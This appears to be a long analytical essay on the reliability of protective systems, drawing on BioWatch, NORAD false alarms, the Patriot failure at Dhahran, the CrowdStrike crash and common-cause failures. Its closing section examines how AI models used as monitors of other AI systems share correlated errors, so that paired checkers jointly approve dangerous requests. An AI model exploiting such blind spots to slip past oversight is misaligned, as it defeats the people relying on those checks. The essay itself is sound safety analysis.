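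Most of the errors involved the bacterium that causes tularemia, which can be fatal. The bacterium has close relatives that are harmless to people, and these apparently triggered false positives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). In 2005 one such alarm led officials to consider closing the National Mall in Washington. Health authorities decided to disregard the alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

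The Department of Homeland Security objected to the term "false positive" because it considered the tests to have correctly detected the DNA they were designed to find, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. That reasonably describes the chemistry, but a city official deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether there has been an attack. Repeating the test would not have helped, since it would have found the same DNA. Independent confirmation could come from growing the organism in a laboratory or from patients with symptoms, but both take time.

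The National Academies put the number of BioWatch samples in the millions. BioWatch would have needed 149 million samples to match the earlier example's rate of one false positive per million tests. The example therefore assumed a lower false positive rate than BioWatch's.

Nobody could say how many attacks BioWatch would miss. Its stated aim was to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but HSToday, a news site on homeland security, reports that twelve years after deployment the Department of Homeland Security still had no technical performance requirements for it. The department had commissioned several tests, but GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that the department could not interpret the results without such requirements. The report advised against any upgrades until the department had established what the existing system could do.

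A false alarm is noticed immediately and embarrasses someone. A missed event goes unnoticed until people fall ill, and if no attack ever occurs, poor sensitivity may never be discovered. Operators therefore face constant pressure to reduce false alarms and almost none to preserve sensitivity. According to an appendix to GAO's *BioWatch Technical Capabilities*, the Department of Homeland Security adjusted BioWatch to reduce false positives. Because the department had no required sensitivity for the system, it could not judge whether such changes made BioWatch miss too many real events.

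Frequent false alarms can also cause missed events by leading people to ignore the detector. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let this happen with missile warnings. If a network detected 90% of attacks but officials dismissed one genuine alarm in four, they would recognize only about 68% of attacks.

### Sequencing sewage and air

BioWatch tests for a few specific pathogens. The metagenomic networks that sample sewage and airport air don't have this limit, but each additional organism they check for adds another chance of a false alarm. If software compares each sample with 1,000 dangerous organisms and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about one sample in 1,000 will produce a false alarm. A network that tests one sample a day at each of 1,000 sites would therefore average about one false alarm a day.

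Maurer proposes testing water supplies for DNA sequences that every bacterium needs to live, because even an engineered organism would have to contain them. But harmless bacteria also contain them and are present in almost any water, so the test would constantly raise false alarms. Maurer reports a milder form of this problem among companies that make DNA to order. Their lists of dangerous organisms flag so many harmless orders for human review that screening is impractical for firms filling up to 1,000 orders a day. Testing for signs of genetic engineering would be narrower, but it could still raise false alarms because laboratories and hospitals use engineered viruses for legitimate purposes such as gene therapy.

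How often a laboratory misses an event depends largely on how much of each sample it reads. Suppose a new virus accounts for one in a billion genetic fragments in a city's sewage, and the laboratory reads a billion fragments. On average it will see one fragment of the virus, but 37% of samples will yield none. If the laboratory requires two fragments before raising an alarm, to guard against contamination from another sample, it will miss the virus 74% of the time. Reading ten billion fragments cuts the miss rate to about 0.05%, but costs more.

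An epidemic, though, gives the network more than one chance to detect it. If the virus doubles its share of the sewage between samples, the laboratory reading a billion fragments has a 97% chance of raising the alarm by the third sample. If the alarm comes at the third sample, the high threshold has delayed it by two doublings, and there are roughly four times as many infections, but the network has not missed the epidemic. An aerosol attack on a subway may be over in an hour, and a missile attack in 30 minutes, so detectors for those have far fewer chances to catch an event they missed at first.

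These figures are illustrative, and the networks don't yet have enough data to replace them. CASPER's two years of sewage sampling at 27 sites amount to at most 54 site-years. Even if there were no false alarms in that time, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about one per 18 site-years. At that rate, a network of 1,000 sites would have about 55 false alarms a year. The missed-event rate is even harder to measure, because no known engineered epidemic has passed through the network. Seasonal influenza is a partial substitute. It shows how soon a virus becomes detectable in sewage, but not whether the software would detect an unfamiliar virus, because the software can already recognize influenza.

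### Detectors that fail silently

A site in the 1,000-site network would give a false alarm about once in 2,700 years, and a real alarm far less often, so it would normally report nothing. It would also report nothing if its pump seized up or its software discarded every result, and operators could not tell from the output that it had failed.

How much an undetected sensor fault matters depends on how often somebody tests the sensor. Suppose a sensor breaks without any outward sign once in ten years on average, and is repaired only when a test reveals the fault. It will be out of action about 0.4% of the time with monthly tests and about 5% with yearly tests. If nobody tests it for a century, it will be broken for about 90% of that time, so a sensor that detects 90% of attacks when working will detect only about 9% overall. A long period without alarms is therefore poor evidence that the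 world is safe, unless there is separate evidence that the detectors were working.

Noise can hide a real event as effectively as a dead sensor can. Senators Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion at the command posts on 3 June 1980 after officers had decided that the data were false. They asked, but did not answer, whether the staff could have handled a real attack that came just after stray data.

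### Test signals

Operators can detect silent failures by sending a signal that should cause an alarm and checking whether it does. NORAD's constant line message partly served this purpose, because a command post that stopped receiving it would know at once that the line was down. A test that more closely resembles an attack exercises more of the system, but it can also do more damage if someone mistakes it for a real attack. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both came from test signals of a sort.

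Before November 1979, NORAD officials had recommended a separate computer for testing, according to the National Security Archive, but the request failed for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts the cost of the test facility that followed at $16 million. In the meantime, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible.

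Test data got through again less than four months later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases on consecutive days. On 5 March a computer at a radar station that was not yet in service classified a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as genuine. The attempt to make this mistake impossible had failed, but staff recognized it immediately because everyone involved had had 72 hours' notice, warning lights were on at NORAD and a voice line was open to all the command posts.

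Announcing a drill in advance has drawbacks. People who expect a drill may dismiss a real attack that arrives during it, and their response to the drill does not show how they would react to a surprise. Testing a separate copy of the system in another building also has limits, because it can reveal faults in the software but not a broken wire in the original. After June 1980, NORAD changed the message it used to check its communication lines to a format that nobody could confuse with a warning. The new message still proved that the line worked, but it no longer tested the fields that would carry the number of missiles in an attack. NORAD therefore added programs to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and a display of what it was sending to everyone else.

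A pathogen network could test itself by adding harmless synthetic DNA to some samples without telling the laboratory which ones. The DNA should carry a marker sequence that no natural organism has, and a separate body should hold the list of markers and check every alarm against it before anyone does more than take another sample. This would test the collection, the laboratory work and much of the software together, and repeated trials would measure the network's sensitivity. However, the test DNA could contaminate later samples. Software that learns to discard the marker could also discard a real pathogen to which someone had deliberately added it, so the network should change the markers often and never let a marker cancel an alarm automatically.

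## Software faults and updates that reach every copy at once

A detector with a well-chosen threshold can still fail because of a mistake in its code, and an update can spread that mistake to every site within minutes. All large programs contain faults, but faults in protective software are more dangerous because of how that software has to work.

Protective software usually has high privileges. On a personal computer, security software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. When an ordinary program crashes, the computer keeps running, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine. Security companies accept this risk because code in the kernel can detect every program that starts, block a malicious one before it runs, and load before most malware does. A global protective system would need similar control over interceptors, quarantines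 or data centres.

Security software also has to change quickly, because attackers change their methods. A company that makes accounting software can test a new version for six months before releasing it, but a security company that did so would leave its customers exposed to six months of new attacks. It therefore builds a channel that can alter every copy within hours, and a faulty update spreads through that channel as fast as a good one.

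Finally, protective software rarely runs in the emergency it was built for. Millions of people use word processors every day and report faults, but the code that handles a missile attack may run only in tests and simulations for decades. By the rule of three, no practical period of running without incident can make up for this lack of real use.

### Parnas and the software for "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), set up a panel on the computing it would need. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software. He had no general objection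 to weapons work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

He starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If a beam holds at ten tonnes and at twenty, an engineer can be confident that it holds at fifteen, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the beam. Software lacks this continuity, so one altered digit can send a program down a completely different path, and a large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Computer chips also have an enormous number of states, but unlike most programs, they consist largely of copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively.

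According to Parnas, software becomes reliable as people use it and programmers repair the failures. He described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Software for the Strategic Defense Initiative could not be corrected this way. A realistic test would need a full-scale attack with decoys whose design only the enemy knew. A real war would end too quickly for anyone to correct the program, and the designers could not predict which computers and links would survive its opening minutes. Better programming methods would reduce the number of errors but would not remove the need for realistic testing. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

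Others thought Parnas had given up too early. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reports their complaint that he had judged a concept nobody had fully developed yet, when the panel's purpose was to explore such problems and try to solve them. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas doubted that anyone could write down correctly what this particular program should do, and had not claimed that such a law existed.

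The most detailed reply was *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, the panel he had left. It agreed that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's own nuclear missiles, which people trusted. If a missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly that proportion in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The panel therefore wanted a defence made of loosely connected groups of satellites, so that tests of a small part would predict the performance of the whole. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases, while causing many of the difficulties with reliability and testing. It also recommended extensive simulation and regular exercises in which the deployed system would process simulated attacks.

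This is a good answer to the problem of complexity, but a weaker one to the problem of unrealistic tests. The sixteen hits in twenty predict wartime performance only if war does not reveal a fault that all the missiles share. Groups of satellites could have separate sensors and links but still all run the same program, with the same wrong assumption about enemy decoys.

The two sides also judged the system by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's aim literally, so he thought a single serious failure would defeat it. The panel expected early deployments only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and a defence that often failed could still do that. Parnas's standard is more relevant to most global protective systems, because doubt about success may deter an attacker but has no effect on a virus that is already spreading. However, his argument mostly explains why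 a defence might fail during an attack, which bears on e, the share of catastrophes a system prevents. It has much less bearing on q, the chance that the system itself causes a catastrophe. Nobody built the defence Reagan described, so neither forecast was tested.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Six years later, a software fault caused a smaller missile defence to fail in combat. The Patriot was an American system designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War of 1991 the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast, and left some batteries running for days. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage a Scud on 25 February.

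After the Patriot's radar first detected an object, the computer used the object's speed and the time to predict where a Scud would be a moment later. The radar then processed only echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counted as a Scud.

The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To use the count in its prediction, the computer had to convert it to seconds, and its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer cut off the digits that didn't fit. GAO's figures imply an error of about one ten-millionth of a second per tick, which accumulated over 36,000 ticks an hour.

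| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in a third of a second. After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width, so an incoming Scud would be outside it and the Patriot could not track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. It never engaged the Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

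Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a shift of 20% after eight hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, officials could have calculated that it would reach 50% after 20 hours. They did not do this calculation, and they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, users could have reset the clock by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

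American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The fear was reasonable, since any addition to a protective system can break it, but without recorders the Americans were less likely to notice the loss of accuracy that the Israelis found by using them.

The failure partly supports Parnas. Programmers modified the Patriot's software six times during the war as they learned about Scuds, the kind of repair he said SDI would not allow. Every Patriot with the old software also had the fault, so a second battery that had run for the same hundred hours would have been no backup. But this was a failure to protect, and most people at Dhahran were no worse off than they would have been without a Patriot. A faulty update to security software in 2024 caused harm more directly.

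### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike changes that part only in occasional, heavily tested releases, but it much more often sends out small files describing what the latest attacks look like. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed [about 8.5 million Windows machines], according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines and hospitals.

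CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of Falcon added a check for attacks on the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The check's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This made no difference for five months, because every file that used the check had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing input.

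One of the new entries on 19 July contained a specific pattern for the 21st input. The next time Windows notified Falcon of activity on one of those channels, Falcon looked for a 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows itself crashed.

Several checks had missed the mismatch:

- CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st place.
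- A stress test used an entry that matched any value, so it too passed.
- A validation program compared the new file with the written definition. The file had 21 fields, as the definition required, so the program approved it.
- Falcon did not check, while running, that an item existed before reading it.

Microsoft's certification programme did not catch the problem either, because it tests each release of Falcon with the files available at the time, and this file came later. CrowdStrike also released the file without the staged rollout it has since adopted.

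CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but recovery took days. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so that malware cannot get in first. Affected machines therefore kept crashing as they restarted, often before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a recovery mode, one at a time, and delete the file. By 29 July the number of Falcon installations online was back to about 99% of its usual level, within the normal weekly variation.

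CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added the missing check and began testing every field with specific patterns. It now releases these files in stages, lets customers choose when to receive them, and has hired two outside companies to review its code. These changes should prevent a repeat of this fault and many similar ones. A global protective system would also need fast updates to privileged software, but it might have nobody at its remote sites to restart machines by hand.

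### The outages of November 2026

Software repairs can cause failures, just as new features can. In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week, while companies and governments were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had helped to find in widely used software, including a set in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The table lists the causes that the organisations or responsible officials have stated, mostly as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

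| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11–12 November | A hidden defect in its servers |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A network fault involving a router |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | A technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance, which an official linked to PHP repairs |

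Microsoft has given the fullest explanation. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. The defect came with a change that Microsoft began to introduce in the summer. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that together exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's servers could normally handle all three at once. The outage also disrupted Microsoft Defender, the company's security product.

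The fault at the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) quotes the transportation secretary, who blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. The agency described a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. A later automated news summary, AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), attributes the fault to two incompatible router models. These explanations may describe one chain of events, but none involves repairing a flaw that AI had found.

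Only the NSA's outage has been officially linked to such repairs. The agency mentioned only maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after the PHP repairs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported three days later in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network seemed to be working again.

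Adam Segal judged in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* that the failures had separate technical causes, but suggested that hurried repairs might have led to some of them. His colleague James Lindsay wrote in the Council's *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* that repairs to flaws found by AI appeared to be "the culprit" for the outages in general. The published explanations don't support that. Microsoft's defect dates from months before the PHP alert in October, and the company denied that AI agents had caused the outage, although it has not said what its summer change was meant to fix. Apple has not explained the purpose of its update.

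Officials found no evidence that the outages were linked, and the FBI's deputy director told Congress there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Separate failures can still become more frequent for a shared reason. Clayton told the same hearing that organisations were patching and upgrading systems more and more often. If one update in 10,000 causes a serious outage, an organisation that goes from 1,000 updates a year to 5,000 can expect an outage every two years instead of every ten, even if it tests each update as carefully as before. Nobody has published figures showing whether this happened in November.

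Lindsay thinks a delayed flight is worth accepting to prevent far more damaging attacks. That is probably right for ordinary services, because the outages were short and people had other ways to manage. The same trade-off is harder to accept in a system that must work on one particular day.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, engineers release an update to a small share of machines first, and to the rest only if nothing breaks. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so a first stage of a few thousand machines would have exposed the fault within minutes and spared millions of others.

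Rarer faults take larger stages to detect. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 10,000 each day. A stage of 1,000 machines for one day has only a 10% chance of revealing the fault, while a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Such a fault may do little harm even if it gets through, because only a few machines fail at a time and operators can respond. A fault is more dangerous if it stays hidden until something triggers it on every machine at once. The Patriot's clock error would have passed any trial shorter than about 20 hours, and Microsoft's defect stayed hidden from the summer to November. A fault that only a real attack can trigger would pass a stage of any size.

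The first machines to receive an update also have to resemble the rest. If a pathogen network tested each update first at its best-equipped laboratories, the tests might show nothing about how the update behaves on an old computer with a poor connection.

Rollback returns a machine to the previous version if the new one fails. Automatic rollback needs a small separate program that starts first, detects repeated crashes and restores the old version without using the network. CrowdStrike's customers needed something like this, because withdrawing the file from the company's servers did nothing for machines that were already crashing. But a rollback also brings back any flaw the update was meant to repair, and an attacker may deliberately cause crashes to restore that flaw. Rollback also can't undo physical effects, such as the launch of an interceptor or the release of organisms into the environment.

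Automatic recovery can also make a failure worse. When Microsoft's servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed their traffic. In general, this helps when a few servers have broken, but if heavy load triggers the fault, the extra traffic can push the remaining servers into the same state.

### Keeping crashes away from the core

Another safeguard is to move protective code out of the kernel, the core of the operating system that everything else depends on. On Windows, this means running security software in user space, where ordinary programs run. A faulty file there might crash the security program, but the computer would keep working. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, but that much work remains before a robust product could do without any kernel code. Code outside the kernel can monitor less of the system, and malware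 that loads earlier may be able to disable it.

This turns a crash into a missed event. A hospital would usually prefer a computer without protection to no computer, but an operator guarding a laboratory with dangerous pathogens might prefer the doors to stay locked. Designers therefore have to choose the default state for each use.

A global protective system could apply the same principle on a larger scale. The software that recognises threats would be updated often but could not act on its own. A much smaller, rarely changed program would take the actions, and it would accept only a few kinds of request from the first. A bad update to the threat-recognition software could then produce wrong requests, but it could not remove the limits on what the system does with them. This division would not have saved the soldiers at Dhahran, because the fault there was in a calculation that the Patriot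 needed to work.

### What a proof can show

Programmers can also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. In a machine-checked proof, another program verifies every step. In 1985, Parnas gave several reasons not to rely on program proofs for SDI. Every proof he had seen covered a program of well under 500 lines, and he expected that nobody except the author would read a very long proof.

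Those two objections are much weaker than they were. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, after years of expert work. AI can now write many such proofs, which greatly reduces the work involved, and a proof checker is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones. For some faults, this is the best safeguard available. A proof that Falcon could never read beyond the end of a list would have ruled out the crash of July 2024, whatever the update contained.

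His objection about specifications still holds. A correct proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. CrowdStrike's validation program had a simple version of this flaw, because it checked that the file matched a definition that did not match the code. Similarly, a proof that the Patriot's clock was accurate enough for an aircraft defence that moved every few hours could have been correct, and the battery at Dhahran would still have missed the Scud. Proofs also normally assume that the hardware works, so one would not have prevented the false missile warnings that a faulty chip put on American screens in 1980.

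How useful proof is to a protective system depends on what its designers try to prove. Nobody can write a mathematical description that covers every engineered pathogen, so nobody can prove that a detector will recognise them all. Designers can much more easily specify that the system must never act without two separate approvals, or never shut down more than one region in a day. Proving that the system obeys such rules does little to raise e, but it can limit q and the damage from a single mistake. People still have to check that the rules are the right ones, and if the same AI writes the rules, the code and the proof, one misunderstanding could end up in all three.

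### Slow releases and fast threats

Every stage of a rollout delays protection for the machines that come last. If one update in 1,000 would disable every machine that installs it, sending weekly updates to all machines at once creates about a 5% chance of total failure each year. With daily updates, the chance is 31%. A first stage that caught 95% of these faults would reduce the annual chance with weekly updates to about 0.26%. That is still about five times the 0.05% limit from the earlier example, so the system would pass that test only if a total failure did much less damage than the catastrophe it guards against.

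Suppose an attack is under way and the number of victims doubles every six hours. Delaying an update by a day means 16 times as many victims when it arrives, while delaying it by an hour means about 12% more. An hour is enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, so a short first stage gives much of the protection with relatively few additional victims. Longer stages catch slower faults, but each extra day multiplies the number of victims by 16.

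Attackers can also use the delay. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google has warned that attackers use AI to work out which flaw each security update repairs. Once the first machines have received an update, attackers may know enough to attack those still waiting. Keeping the first stage secret or very short reduces this problem, but it gives engineers fewer machines to learn from.

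The corrected software took ten days to reach Dhahran because the Army had to arrange wartime transport, not because it was being cautious. Installing any new version also meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two. The Army could have immediately sent a message clearly ordering crews to restart the system every few hours. When a simple, reversible measure like this exists, operators can use it right away and still test the full repair properly.

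Some designers try to avoid the conflict by sending data quickly and code slowly. A pathogen network could distribute the genetic sequence of a new virus within an hour while keeping its software unchanged for months. But CrowdStrike had this arrangement, and the data caused the crash. Sending data quickly is safe only if the program that reads it can reject or survive any file. Engineers can test this with millions of random files and, increasingly, prove it.

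A half-hour missile attack would be over before even a one-hour stage of an update rollout finished, so a missile defence system has to use whatever software version it is running when the attack begins.

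## Backups that fail together, and distributed designs

The software running when an attack begins may contain a fault, so the natural precaution is a second system that can take over. This is called redundancy, and it works well against parts that wear out or break at random, but badly when both systems contain the same mistake. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical units that ran the same program to calculate its position and movement. When a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the program to store, the backup shut down, and the main unit followed less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute of launch.

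### How much a backup is worth

The beta-factor model estimates how much shared causes weaken a backup. It treats each system as a channel, meaning one complete route from input to output, and divides the channel's failures into those that happen to it alone and those whose cause also disables the other channel. The shared fraction is called β. If each channel fails with probability Q when it is needed, then

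chance that both fail = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)²

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. With no shared causes, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of each channel's failures come from shared causes (β = 5%), those causes make both fail 50 times in a million, and coincidence adds about one more. Both channels then fail together about 50 times as often as designers would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

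Adding a third channel hardly helps, because in this model a shared cause disables all three. Total failures fall only from 51 in a million to 50. Halving β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause, would nearly halve total failures. Once a system has two good channels, it usually makes more sense to look for what they have in common than to add a third.

The size of β depends on the equipment. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates how often parts fail together in American nuclear power plants, whose operators have reported such failures for decades. In data from 1997 to 2015, about 2% of failure events in pairs of parts disabled both, which gives a β of about 4%. Data from 1991 to 2005 gave a figure twice as high, so operators can apparently reduce shared failures as they learn what causes them.

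Some cases are much worse than these averages. When extreme conditions clogged the screens that filter a plant's cooling water, both screens of a pair clogged in about 15% of events. Shared causes also produce unwanted actions. When motor-operated valves moved without a command, all four valves in a group moved in about 1% of events, roughly four times the general rate at which whole groups of four fail together. The rate of joint unwanted actions may be the more worrying one for a system that controls interceptors or quarantines.

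A new protective system would have no such records. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, engineers can instead estimate β by scoring a checklist of design and operating practices. The result is still a guess, and it may be badly wrong for a kind of system that nobody has operated before.

Different devices can also fail together if they all have to survive the same event. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recount how an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The accident supports having many layers, since the last one held, but it also shows that multiplying four small failure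 probabilities together can understate the risk, because one accident can defeat several mechanisms.

A modest β makes confirmed alarms much less reliable in the biological detection network described earlier, where an alarm that passed two independent tests was real about 96% of the time. Suppose 5% of the first test's false alarms also pass the second, perhaps because both tests react to the same harmless relative of a pathogen. False alarms would then pass both tests about once in 54 years instead of once in 2,700, and only about 30% of confirmed alarms would be real. If the second test rejected every other false alarm, the 30% figure would rise by less than half a percentage point. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 79%.

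### Programs written separately

Two copies of one program share every fault in it, so from the 1970s some engineers proposed N-version programming. Several teams separately write programs to do the same job, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more.

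Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at the two universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

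Knight and Leveson had tested small programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded only that calculations that assume programs fail independently exaggerate the method's benefits, not that the method was useless. Its supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

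Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers used the original specification, 23 AI models and three programming languages, and accepted 48 versions. At least two versions failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many versions made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, and changing the programming language or the company behind the model did not reliably remove it.

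Majority voting still helped. Single versions failed 387 times per million on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removed only the faults that programs did not share, so more than one group in twenty still failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern over 224 problems. Voting among three or five AI-written programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written them all.

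### AI systems that check other AI systems

A protective system built in the next few years would probably use AI to interpret its data and a second AI to check the first. The check is less useful the more often the two make the same mistake.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random guessing would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. If that trend has continued, the strongest models of 2026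 may be the least independent of one another.

Models' errors can overlap more in specialised subjects. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model scored over 90%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

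Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families on a test of reading comprehension, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions out of 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. An official who took nine matching answers as near certainty would be making a serious mistake.

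Evidence is mixed on whether such panels are worth having. In Kohli's study, the best single model matched or beat the panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judging set-ups that checked product descriptions were worth only 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel is probably most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best, which would often be the case with a new threat.

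Choosing a checker from a different company may do less than it appears. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and worked out how often both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

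When the researchers judged the models by one reading of their internal states, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading those states, shared errors rose slightly.

Those models were wrong fairly often, so many of their shared errors were coincidences. Correlation matters much more when errors are rarer. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves one dangerous request in 100. If their errors were independent, both would approve one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both approve about one in 330, and almost none of those cases are coincidences. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces the rate to about one in 480, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to about one in 660. A designer should therefore not accept a much weaker checker for the sake of variety.

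Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The operator of a pathogen network could ask its models whether a genetic sequence is dangerous and, separately, whether it is harmless. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and those cases are the most likely to mislead an operator.

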